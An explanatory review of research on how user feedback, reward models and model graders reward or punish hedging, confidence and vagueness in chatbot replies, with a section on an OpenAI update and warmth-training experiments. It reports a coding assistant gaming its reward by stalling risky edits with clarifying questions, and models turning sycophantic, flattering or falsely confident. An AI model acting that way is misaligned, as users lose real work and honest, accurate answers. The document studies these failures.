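Annotators' preferences remained the main reward, but they could also be misleading. One reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users, while another, trained on internal conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, a measure of active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

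A style problem can persist after the reward is corrected. In one experiment, the team removed every emoji from replies before scoring them, so the reward model couldn't favour emojis. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the model copying and amplifying the style of earlier messages in the training conversations.

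Over the 15 versions, the share of replies that a model judge classified as preachy fell from about 25% to under 18%. OpenAI published no such figure for GPT-5.3 Instant. Meta's goal was engagement, so its results don't show whether the less preachy characters' stated confidence matched their accuracy any better.

Product feedback can also make an assistant too cautious. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a coding assistant from the company Cursor, which bases part of the reward on the edits the assistant makes to users' code. The assistant learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the assistant was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Meta's chatbot had instead asked fewer questions, because they rarely earned hearts, and neither company's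 reward depended on whether a question was needed.

### Learning from the user's next message

Users rarely leave Love reactions, but most long conversations contain feedback in their own words. Someone who asks "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" implies that the first plot was incomplete. When users rephrase a question or complain, they signal that the previous reply was poor, and they often explain why.

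Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 26.5% of the messages retried the same request with some feedback, and only 1.25% were praise. After the fifth turn, retries with feedback made up 83% of messages.

Developers can turn such messages into scores in several ways. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses keywords, so "thanks" counts in a reply's favour and "incorrect" or "redo" counts against it. *WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model on four ordered levels of user reaction. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict before scoring it. That check matters because a follow-up may simply move the task forward, as *UPSHIFT* (2026) notes.

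Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested whether this feedback makes good training data. They labelled 109 conversations from WildChat and Chatbot Arena by hand and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. Training on praise could sometimes make a model worse, because some users praised a model for answering a harmful request that it should have refused.

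The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to find complaints in a larger set of conversations and to write better answers. They fine-tuned two small models on 20,000 such answers at a time and tested them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, and on part of WildBench, which has longer and more detailed ones. These are the results for one of the models, Vicuna-7B, with WildChat data:

| Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench |
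|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to prompts that had drawn complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| Answers revised in light of the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the content of the complaint gave the best result on the short questions and the worst on the detailed ones, where the model did worse than before training. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training taught the model to guess what users want, which hurts when they have already said it. Their detector probably caused some of the noise. It found only 36% of the feedback in the hand-labelled conversations, and 39% of the messages it identified as feedback were something else.

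Jin and colleagues got better results with a different method. They had Llama 3.1 8B revise each unsatisfactory reply using the user's follow-up, then trained the model to prefer the revision to the original. They also gave it a short summary of each user's habits. A judge model compared its answers to held-out WildChat messages with ChatGPT's original answers. The untrained Llama won 32.5% of these comparisons, a version trained on replies rewritten without the feedback won 46.3%, and the version trained with the feedback won 52.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from rewriting, and user feedback added about six points. In a small study, ten people also preferred the trained model to the original 72.6% of the time.

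These gains depended on a filter. Jin and colleagues used a conventional reward model to discard revisions that scored below the original, along with other poor data. Without the filter, the gain on the user-based test fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. A revision that added a needed "probably" would therefore be kept only if the reward model scored it no lower than the original.

In a separate experiment, simulated users pointed out where 10,000 mathematical solutions went wrong but did not correct them. Training on the revised solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. Unlike actual users, the simulated users always pointed to a real error, because people had already checked the solutions step by step.

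The summaries of users' habits also point to different tastes than Meta's hearts do. Among 5,000 WildChat users, 84.5% appeared to prefer serious, formal replies and 4.9% casual, friendly ones. WildChat users were mostly getting tasks done, while hearts cluster in emotional conversations, so a developer who studied only hearts would misjudge what users in general want.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, respond directly to Liu and colleagues. They asked models to improve faulty replies with and without the user's feedback. On real conversations, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. When only the reply written with feedback fixed the problem, a strong judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred that reply in 34% of cases for the large model and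 54% for the small one. Earlier studies that relied on such judges may therefore have underrated feedback. The figures for real conversations are uncertain because a model also decided which problems counted as fixed, and it agreed only weakly with human annotators on those conversations.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that only 48% of the real feedback applied to everyone who might ask the same question. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the correction is useful for that user, but a model trained on it might give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. Similarly, one user's "just give me a straight answer" could teach a model to drop a caveat that other people need.

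*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) shows how a complaint could affect a single word. The method compares how likely the model was to write each word originally with how likely it would be if it had already seen the user's follow-up:

signal = ln(probability with the follow-up) − ln(probability without it)

Suppose a model gave "definitely" a probability of 0.5 when it wrote the word, but would give it 0.05 after reading the user's reply, "that's wrong". The signal is ln(0.05) − ln(0.5), or about −2.3, so training makes the word less likely. If the model had written "probably" and the user had replied "stop hedging", training would make "probably" less likely in the same way, whether or not the doubt was justified.

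### Which signals could reward a good hedge?

| Signal | Who supplies it | How soon | What it confounds | Could it reward a well-placed hedge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs | The few users who click | Usually within minutes | Accuracy with agreement, flattery and mood | Rarely, since doubt often disappoints before it proves useful |
| Reactions such as hearts | About one Meta AI reply in 1,000 | Often as the chat ends | Quality with warmth and farewells | Hardly ever |
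| Side-by-side choices | Users asked to compare two replies | Immediately | Substance with length, format and tone | Only if the chooser knows the answer or values candour |
| Error flags | Users who notice a mistake | Minutes to months | Having errors with having errors that people notice | Yes, if users flag hedged errors less, but it also rewards hedging everything |
| Follow-up messages | Anyone who continues the chat | In the next message | A poor reply with a vague request or a new step in the task | Sometimes, if the user has checked the claim and reports back |
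| Return visits | Every user, by returning or staying away | Days or weeks | Trust with habit, need and enjoyment | In principle, but nobody could trace a visit to one hedge |

Thumbs-up ratings may also reward unwarranted certainty. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting users' beliefs, values or actions got more thumbs-up than the baseline. In some of the conversations that worried the researchers, the assistant gave definitive moral verdicts on people it had never met, or confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. The researchers can't tell how far the higher ratings reflect a real wish to defer to the assistant.

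Passive signals, such as mouse and eye movements, would include people who never click. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) found that these movements contributed more than reply length to a model's predictions of which reply a user preferred. But these signals record how a user reacts to a reply, so they can't show whether its claims were true.

Combining signals might work better. Suppose three assistants each answer 10,000 questions and get 2,000 wrong. Users flag 10% of unhedged wrong answers and 4% of hedged ones, and they complain about 1% of hedged correct answers. One assistant hedges selectively, on 1,500 of its wrong answers and 500 of its correct ones.

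| Assistant | Error flags | Complaints about needless hedges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hedges | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Hedges everything | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Hedges selectively | 110 | 5 | 115 |

Error flags and complaints together favour the assistant that hedges selectively, as long as a complaint is weighted more than 0.4 times and less than 18 times as heavily as a flag. Flags alone would favour the assistant that hedges everything, and complaints alone would favour the one that never hedges. The rates are invented, and the result depends on users being more forgiving of a mistake that came with a warning. A developer could test that assumption by comparing how often users flag hedged and unhedged errors of similar seriousness.

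## How reward models and graders score hedged answers

If a reward model gives lower scores to replies that contain "probably", training will tend to remove the word, even if no user complained about it. Researchers can test for this penalty by giving a public reward model the same answer with and without a hedge and comparing the scores.

### A heavy penalty for doubt

Zhou and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2023 on a reward model from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that built an open chat assistant. They combined 30 phrases that language models often use to introduce an answer, such as "I think it's", with questions of the form "What is the capital of X?". The table compares the average score for each kind of opening with how often people relied on it in a separate experiment by the same team.

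| Opening of the answer | Average reward score | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 | 86.3% |
| Booster | 0.82 | 89.4% |
| Hedge | −1.86 | 9.5% |

Plain replies score nearly 5.9 points higher on average than hedged ones. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model predicts that annotators would choose a plain reply over a hedged one 99.7% of the time, and over a boosted one 96% of the time.

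The reward model scored answers that opened with boosters such as "I'm 100% certain" much lower than plain statements, even though people relied on the two about equally. This suggests that its scores don't simply track how confident a reply sounds. Perhaps good answers in its training data seldom began with such phrases.

Zhou and colleagues describe the scored response as the introductory phrase itself, so the reward model's input may not have included the name of a capital. Penalizing a hedge can be reasonable when two assistants both give the right capital, because it favors the one that isn't guessing. The penalty does harm when it also applies to wrong answers, where the hedge is a useful warning, and this test couldn't separate the two cases.

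### What the annotators had chosen

A reward model learns from annotators' choices, so Zhou and colleagues also examined four public datasets used to train the OpenAssistant model. These included OpenAI's comparisons of web-based answers and of summaries, and Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless replies. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Boosters were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% versus 2.72%).

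In direct comparisons, annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than boosted ones. They chose plain texts 9% more often than boosted ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that annotators were biased against uncertainty but had no preference for displays of certainty.

These differences are much smaller than the gap in the reward model's scores, but the two are hard to compare directly. Hedging was almost the only thing that varied in the test, while the texts in the datasets also differed in many other ways.

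The choices also don't prove a bias against hedges, because hedged texts may have been worse in other ways. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of language models, 32% of hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of boosted ones. An annotator who saw one answer of each kind, chose the correct one if only one was correct, and otherwise picked at random would choose the boosted answer about 60% of the time, even while ignoring the wording. The accuracy figures come from different texts, so they don't show that accuracy caused the preference, but a fair test would need to show annotators the same claim with and without its hedge.

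For their 2023 study *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had models write answers that varied in assertiveness. They found that annotators underestimated the number of factual errors in assertive answers. Annotators can therefore reward confident wording even if they don't like it, because they miss errors in the answer.

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues more broadly that human raters reward confidence and penalise doubt, so training produces assistants that make things up politely. The essay relies on earlier studies and sample conversations rather than a new experiment. In one conversation, a commercial model gives the current time in Tokyo to the minute, then admits when challenged that it has no access to real-time data.

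Zhou and colleagues' data support only part of this claim. If annotators had rewarded confidence as such, boosted texts should have done at least as well as plain ones. DeVilling could reply that a plain statement already sounds confident, and the essay's examples are mostly plain statements. On that reading, annotators reward the absence of doubt rather than explicit certainty. An assistant trained on their choices would drop both "probably" and "definitely" and word nearly everything the same way. OpenAI promised a similar combination in March 2026, with fewer caveats and less declarative phrasing, but has not said that it achieved them this way.

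### Confidence before and after preference training

To find out where overconfidence begins, Zhou and colleagues asked models from different stages of training to express their certainty while answering. Among OpenAI's GPT-3 models, the base model and the version fine-tuned on examples used more hedges than boosters, while the version trained with a reward model did the opposite. Meta's Llama 2 models showed the same reversal between the base and fully trained versions.

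The reward model in their other test preferred plain statements to boosters, but the instruction to express certainty made a plain statement a less suitable reply. Of the two remaining options, boosters scored much higher than hedges.

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave a related result in two calibration curves for multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Each curve plots how often answers are right against the probability the model assigns to them, so perfect calibration gives a straight diagonal line. The pre-trained model's curve was very close to the diagonal, with an expected calibration error of 0.007. After post-training, the error was 0.074, about ten times as large.

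Those are internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, so they don't show how confidently GPT-4 worded its replies. Calibration probably got worse because training concentrates probability on replies that score well, and those probabilities need not match the chance that the replies are correct. Zhou and colleagues tried to counteract this by raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, but the models still used more boosters than hedges.

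In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked two small open models, each before and after preference training, to answer commonsense questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were fairly spread out before preference training but clustered near the top of the scale afterwards.

One of the two models was trained with a separate reward model, and the other with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Both became more confident, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on a separate reward model.

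The researchers then tested whether reward models gave higher scores to replies that stated high confidence. They used RewardBench, a set of reply pairs in which one is known to be better, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the replies, with low numbers from 0 to 3 and high numbers from 7 to 10. When two copies of the same reply differed only in this number, the reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, whether the reply was good or bad. When the better reply had a low number and the worse reply a high one, the models scored the worse reply higher much more often than they did without the numbers.

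This is consistent with the low scores that Zhou and colleagues found for boosters. In both studies, confident answers scored higher than doubtful ones. Only Zhou and colleagues also tested plain statements with no expression of confidence, which scored higher than both.

Higher stated confidence didn't always make calibration worse. Leng and colleagues write that standard preference training worsened calibration, but their detailed results are mixed. For Mistral 7B giving direct answers, expected calibration error rose on five of six question sets, each time by less than two points. For Llama 3 8B, the error fell in nine of twelve comparisons.

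On the GSM8K set of school mathematics problems, for example, Llama's calibration error fell from 0.437 to 0.257 when it reasoned step by step, while its accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. If a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence is its accuracy plus its calibration error, so Llama's stated confidence apparently rose from about 98% to nearly 100%. The error fell only because the model got more answers right. A developer who looked at calibration error alone might miss that the model had almost stopped expressing doubt.

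### Two corrections to the reward

Leng and colleagues tested two ways to correct the reward, both of which work without an answer key. One retrains the reward model. They took pairs of better and worse replies and made two copies of each reply, one with a high confidence number and one with a low one. They then trained the reward model to prefer the high number on the better reply and the low number on the worse reply. The loss for each pair is

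−ln σ(better, high − better, low) − ln σ(worse, low − worse, high)

where each label stands for a reward score and σ is the Bradley–Terry curve that turns a difference in scores into a probability. Suppose a biased reward model adds one point for high confidence in both cases. The better reply contributes a loss of 0.31 and the worse reply 1.31, so most of the correction goes to the score that rewarded misplaced confidence.

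The other method leaves the reward model alone and changes the calculation during reinforcement learning. The reward model first scores the reply with its confidence number removed. The training program compares this score with a running average of recent scores, and then adjusts it:

reward = score + 2 × (score − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

If the average score is 1.0 and a reply scores 1.5, stating 90% confidence raises its reward to 1.9, while stating 20% lowers it to 1.2. If a reply scores 0.5, stating 90% lowers its reward to 0.1, while stating 20% raises it to 0.8, so the assistant now gains by sounding unsure of a poor answer.

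These are the results for Llama 3 8B giving direct answers to the common-sense questions. The last column gives the chance that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Version of the model | Calibration error | Accuracy | Telling right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.208 | 71.8% | 0.589 |
| Standard preference training | 0.173 | 76.4% | 0.582 |
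| Retrained reward model | 0.121 | 77.1% | 0.557 |
| Adjusted reward calculation | 0.046 | 77.0% | 0.584 |

Both corrections improved calibration without losing accuracy, and the adjusted calculation removed most of the error. But neither made the model noticeably better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. On these questions, it mainly became less confident in both. A version of the method for DPO did better in some tests. For Mistral 7B solving math problems step by step, the figure in the last column rose from 0.525 to 0.718.

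General ability hardly suffered. Llama scored 8.05 on MT-Bench with the retrained reward model and 7.87 with the adjusted calculation, compared with 8.00 with standard training.

A weakness of the adjusted reward is that it changes linearly with stated confidence, so the best confidence to state is 100% for any reply that scores above average and 0% for any reply that scores below. An assistant that expects to be right 70% of the time has no particular reason to say 70%, although the penalty for drifting from the starting model may keep it away from the extremes.

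Both methods also treat the preferred reply as the one that deserves confidence. If annotators preferred a false answer because it was well written, the corrected reward would encourage the assistant to state it confidently.

### Retests on newer reward models

The experiments described so far used models that developers have long since replaced. In a more recent study, *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models. Three were from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, including the model that then led RewardBench 2, a widely used ranking of reward models. One was from the Allen Institute for AI, and one was the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested.

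This time the reward models saw complete answers, both right and wrong. The researchers took questions from four sets covering mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, and worded each answer in two ways: "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". They argue that a competent reward model should rank the four possibilities in this order:

1. a correct plain answer
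2. a correct hedged answer
3. a wrong hedged answer
4. a wrong plain answer

All five reward models ranked the wrong answers incorrectly, significantly preferring a plain wrong answer to the same answer with a hedge. Hedging the correct answer also reduced their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average, so in many cases they ranked a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one. This is stronger evidence than the scores for capital cities, because only the wording changed and the penalty applied even where doubt was justified.

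Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the bias without retraining the reward model. A reward model turns each reply into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and its last layer calculates the score from that list. The researchers subtracted the average hidden state of plain answers from the average for hedged answers to get a direction that roughly represents hedging. They then removed the part of each new hidden state that lay along this direction. For example, if a hedge moves the state two units in this direction and the last layer deducts 1.5 points per unit, the hedge lowers the score by 3 points, and the correction restores those points.

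The correction reduced the penalty in all five models, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. After the correction, a reward model still scored the plain wording higher when it had ranked the plain answers correctly, but it scored the hedged wording higher when it had ranked them wrongly. The hidden states evidently contained some information about whether the ranking was correct, which the bias had been masking.

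Fein and colleagues also repeated the test with explicit confidence labels ("low", "medium" and "high"). They measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred on a correct answer and whether the model could pick out that answer. A correlation of 1 is perfect, and 0 means no connection.

| Reward model | Uncorrected | Half-strength correction | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
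| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 |
| OpenAssistant | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 |

The full correction doubled the correlation for one model and cut it by nearly two thirds for another. In the two Llama-based models, stated confidence was apparently more closely related to real knowledge, so removing all of it discarded useful information. A developer would have to tune the correction for each reward model and check the result against questions with known answers.

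Correcting a bias in a reward model can create the opposite bias, as happened with answer length. The OpenAssistant model favoured long answers. Developers of newer reward models selected their training data to remove that preference, but Fein and colleagues found that several of these models penalised long answers so much that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. An attempt to stop reward models penalising hedges could overshoot in the same way and teach an assistant to hedge everything.

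A linear correction also didn't work for sycophancy. Even when a reward model could identify the right answer by itself, it favored agreement with a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. Removing that bias also reduced agreement with users who were right, or had other drawbacks. The penalty for hedges looks fairly easy to fix by comparison.

The main experiment used a single, rather strong hedge, and a reward model might score answers with "probably" higher than those with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The experiment compared hedged answers only with plain ones, so the low score for boosters in 2023 still needs a retest. All the questions had checkable answers, unlike many requests for advice.

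Fein and colleagues also tested reward models rather than assistants trained with them. A biased reward model won't necessarily produce an overconfident assistant, because developers combine it with other rewards, example replies and written guidelines. GPT-5.3 Instant became better at hedging where uncertainty was irreducible in OpenAI's health evaluation, which suggests that a developer can improve hedging in at least one field. Outsiders can't test how the private reward models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini treat hedges.

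### Language models as graders

Developers also use ordinary language models as graders by asking them which of two replies is better. Some graders compare finished assistants for a benchmark and others supply preferences for training, so a bias against hedges can affect both the assistant and the test of whether it has improved.

The EMBER test, which Lee and colleagues introduced in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), measures this bias. It adds hedges or boosters to answers without changing their content, then checks whether a grader's verdict changes. None of the graders in the study, including GPT-4o, was fully robust. They tended to mark down both kinds of answer, and hedged answers more heavily. Zhou and colleagues found the same order in the OpenAssistant reward model, which scored plain statements highest, then boosters, then hedges. GPT-4o is now an old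 model, so the size of the effect may differ in current graders.

### Why vagueness isn't hedging

Even if reward models punish doubt, they do not always favour precise answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found that they often favour vague ones, which make many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. In the paper's example, a specific answer about exercise explains that it reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague answer says, without any hedging, that exercise helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being.

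Vagueness and hedging can therefore occur separately or together, as in these invented answers about toothache:

| | Specific | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "Ibuprofen will ease the pain within an hour." | "Painkillers help with discomfort and support recovery." |
| Hedged | "Ibuprofen will probably ease the pain within an hour." | "Painkillers probably help with discomfort and support recovery." |

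Bharadwaj and colleagues tested for vagueness with 100 questions, mostly about research on language processing, where readers need detail. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to be vaguer, and then rewrote the vague version to be specific again. Each pair consisted of the two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting would largely cancel out. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models and three graders: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

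The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs, and they chose the vague answer much more often than people did. The graders were also too fond of vague answers. (The paper calls such disagreement "miscalibration", but it has nothing to do with whether stated confidence matches accuracy.)

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that annotators may have penalised vague claims less in the training data because such claims are harder to prove false. They created extra training pairs in which the rejected reply was deliberately vague. Further training on these pairs reduced the reward models' disagreement with people over vagueness by 22.8 points and barely changed the models' general performance.

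This finding is consistent with the penalty for hedges, and the two biases could reinforce each other. Suppose an assistant is unsure whether ibuprofen will work within an hour. Saying "probably" would lower its score, so it could instead say that painkillers help with discomfort, which sounds certain and is almost impossible to fault. Training on such a reward could therefore lead assistants to replace useful, honestly hedged claims with uninformative ones.

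An assistant that replaces hedged, specific claims with vague, unhedged ones might score better on a calibration test, because vague claims are rarely false and can rightly be stated plainly. Neither Fein and colleagues nor Bharadwaj and colleagues tested whether training leads assistants to do this. A developer could check by counting the specific claims and hedges in an assistant's answers before and after an update.

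## Style changes that moved accuracy: GPT-6 Luna and the warmth experiments

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to make its replies more concise and less flattering. In OpenAI's tests, the updated version made more factual errors than the previous one. In 2025 Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher of the University of Oxford had trained models to be warmer, almost the opposite change in style, and those models also made more errors.

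### Longer replies on 7 October

OpenAI first released GPT-6 Luna and the larger GPT-6 Sol in September, for office work and coding. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026), the models' answers in technical conversations were slightly shorter than before, with less jargon and fewer low-value details. Sol made about half as many mistakes as its predecessor on conversations where users had flagged errors.

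The versions that OpenAI put into ordinary ChatGPT conversations in October were much wordier. Their system card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), is dated 7 October, and Luna began to reach free users the next day. Wallstreetcn's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026) reports that Luna's average reply on HealthBench Professional, the companion to OpenAI's main health test, grew 81%, from 2,920 characters to 5,289, and that Sol's grew 51%.

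OpenAI corrects for length on this test by deducting 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. The deduction lowered GPT-6 Luna's score from 57.8 to 48.2, compared with a corrected score of 44.1 for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model it replaced. GPT-5.6 Luna's raw score must have been about 46.8, so the raw gain was about 11 points, and the length correction removes almost two thirds of it.

OpenAI said both models also beat their GPT-5.6 predecessors on nearly all its measures of factual accuracy, including questions about medicine, law and finance.

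In tests of conversations with under-18s, Luna's score for avoiding emotional dependence fell from 0.927 to 0.734, and it did worse than GPT-5.6 Luna on self-harm, gore and sexual content. OpenAI attributed the declines to the models' greater willingness to answer informational questions on sensitive subjects, and said human reviewers had found the violations mostly minor. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so the scores don't show how often ordinary users would see such replies. The drop on emotional dependence is still relevant to tone, because a chatbot that flatters a lonely teenager could easily encourage dependence.

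### Shorter replies on 29 October

Three weeks later, OpenAI reversed part of the increase in length. Tom's Guide reports that the update applied to the free and Go plans and to people using ChatGPT without an account. Plus and Pro subscribers get this version only after they use up their GPT-6 message allowance.

OpenAI added an addendum on the update to its list of system cards. Infobae (2026) reports these results from it:

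| Measure | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Average reply length on HealthBench | 3,361 characters | 2,970 characters |
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

Replies became about 12% shorter but were still long. GPT-5.5 Instant averaged roughly 1,900 characters on HealthBench in May, so unless OpenAI has since changed the test, Luna's replies were about 50% longer than that.

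The fall in the main HealthBench score matters more than its size suggests, because the correction for length should have offset the loss from shortening. At May's rate of 2.99 points per 500 characters, the deduction shrank from 8.1 points to 5.8, so the raw score must have fallen from about 58.5 to 54.0. The smaller deduction offset 2.3 of those 4.5 lost points. The other 2.2 are a loss beyond what OpenAI would expect from shortening alone.

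The loss was largest on the hard questions. On HealthBench Consensus, the score fell only from 95.0 to 93.3, but if it measures the share of criteria that replies met, the share they missed rose by a third, from 5.0% to 6.7%. OpenAI's consensus criteria include hedging where uncertainty is irreducible, on which GPT-5.3 Instant had improved in March. A breakdown by criterion would show whether Luna's hedging got worse.

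Chance could account for some of these differences. Infobae gives a standard error of about 0.97 points for the new version on MentalHealthBench, OpenAI's test of conversations about mental health. If the old version had the same standard error and the two results are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 3.05-point drop runs from about 0.4 to 5.7 points. The drop was probably real, but it could have been quite small.

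### Six factual measures, all worse

On all six of OpenAI's measures, the 29 October version had higher factual error rates than the 7 October version but lower rates than GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI showed the rates only in a chart, so the size of the increase is hard to establish.

All six measures rose, but they probably aren't independent. In August OpenAI tested three sets of prompts, and it usually reports both the share of claims that are false and the share of replies with at least one false claim. If the six measures are those two rates for three sets, each pair comes from the same replies and will tend to move together. If the two versions were equally accurate, the chance of every result rising would be 1 in 64 with six independent results, but 1 in 8 with three. The number of prompts and the size of each increase would be much better evidence than the count of measures.

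The two rates can also help to show what went wrong. A shorter reply usually makes fewer claims, so all else being equal, the update should have reduced the share of replies containing an error. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes the reverse in a test of 950 questions on law, research, medicine and programming, where models that reasoned more wrote longer answers with more claims and so had more chances to be wrong. If a typical reply went from 20 claims to 18, and 5% of claims were false before the update, the share of replies containing an error could rise only if more than 5.5% of claims were false afterwards.

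The share of false claims can also rise without any new errors. If an editor deletes two true but obvious claims from a reply with 20 claims, one of them false, the error rate goes from 1 in 20 to 1 in 18, but the share of replies with an error stays the same. If that second share also rose, as it must have if it was among the six measures, deleting true claims can't fully explain the change. Luna either made new errors or kept a false claim that it would previously have corrected.

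### What the comparison leaves open

This comparison is better than most because the versions were only three weeks apart and presumably shared the same underlying model. GPT-5.6 Sol's replies in August were shorter and more accurate than its predecessor's, but improvements from a more capable model can easily hide any accuracy lost to a change in style.

Even so, OpenAI changed length and flattery at the same time, and may have made other changes it didn't announce. The published results give only the combined effect. They show that errors rose in an update OpenAI intended to be less flattering, but they don't confirm that flattery fell. Infobae, citing the AI news site Mixed, notes that OpenAI's announcement included no sample conversations or comparative results on the flattering tone.

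The reported figures also measure accuracy but not stated confidence, so they don't show how well calibrated the new version is. If it put "probably" before most of its additional false claims, a careful reader would have some protection. If it dropped such words to save space, readers would face more errors with fewer warnings, even though the factual error rate could be the same.

OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing results that made its own update look worse. After the GPT-4o rollback, it had promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It may have considered the loss of accuracy acceptable, since the shorter version was still more accurate than the model free users had in September. But users who wanted fewer compliments presumably didn't expect less accurate answers as a result.

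### Training models to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher could isolate the effect of style much better because they trained the models themselves. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), they used five models that are now old: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o.

The researchers took about 1,600 real conversations between people and chatbots, containing some 3,700 replies. They had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to sound warmer, with caring language, a more informal manner and acknowledgement of the user's feelings, and told it to keep the meaning and factual content. They then fine-tuned the five models on the rewritten replies and used an automatic measure of warmth to check that the models had become warmer.

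The researchers compared each warm model with its original on four sets of questions with checkable answers. The table gives the average increase in the error rate.

| Questions | Increase in errors |
|---|---|
| MedQA, medical knowledge | 8.6 percentage points |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 8.4 percentage points |
| Disinfo, conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.2 percentage points |
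| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 4.9 percentage points |

These increases are substantial, since the original models' error rates ranged from about 4% to 35%. Overall, warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which must describe the worse combinations of model and question.

Ibrahim and colleagues then added a personal remark to the same factual questions. The gap between warm and original models widened to about 12 points when the user expressed sadness and narrowed to about 5 when the user expressed deference to the chatbot. The warm models were therefore least reliable for sad users, who most needed correct answers.

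False beliefs had a similar effect. The user asked a question and suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think it's London." Both the warm and original models made more mistakes than before, but the warm models' error rate was about 11 percentage points higher. The gap grew to about 12 points when the user also expressed an emotion. This is sycophancy, although the researchers hadn't trained the models to agree with users.

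### The cold models

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether warmth itself was the cause, since fine-tuning on a few thousand replies in any style might damage a model a little. They trained three of the models (Qwen, the larger Llama and GPT-4o) on the same conversations, rewritten in a cold, impersonal style.

The cold models were about as accurate as the originals and sometimes more accurate, with error rates from 3 percentage points higher to 13 points lower, depending on the model and the test. The warm and cold models had the same amount of training on rewrites of the same conversations, so the warm models' loss of accuracy must have come from something in the warm rewrites.

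On tests of general ability, the warm models did about as well as before, both on MMLU and on school mathematics problems. They also refused harmful requests at a similar rate. A developer who relied on those tests would have approved the warm versions. Asking a model to be warm through its system prompt, without training, also reduced accuracy, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

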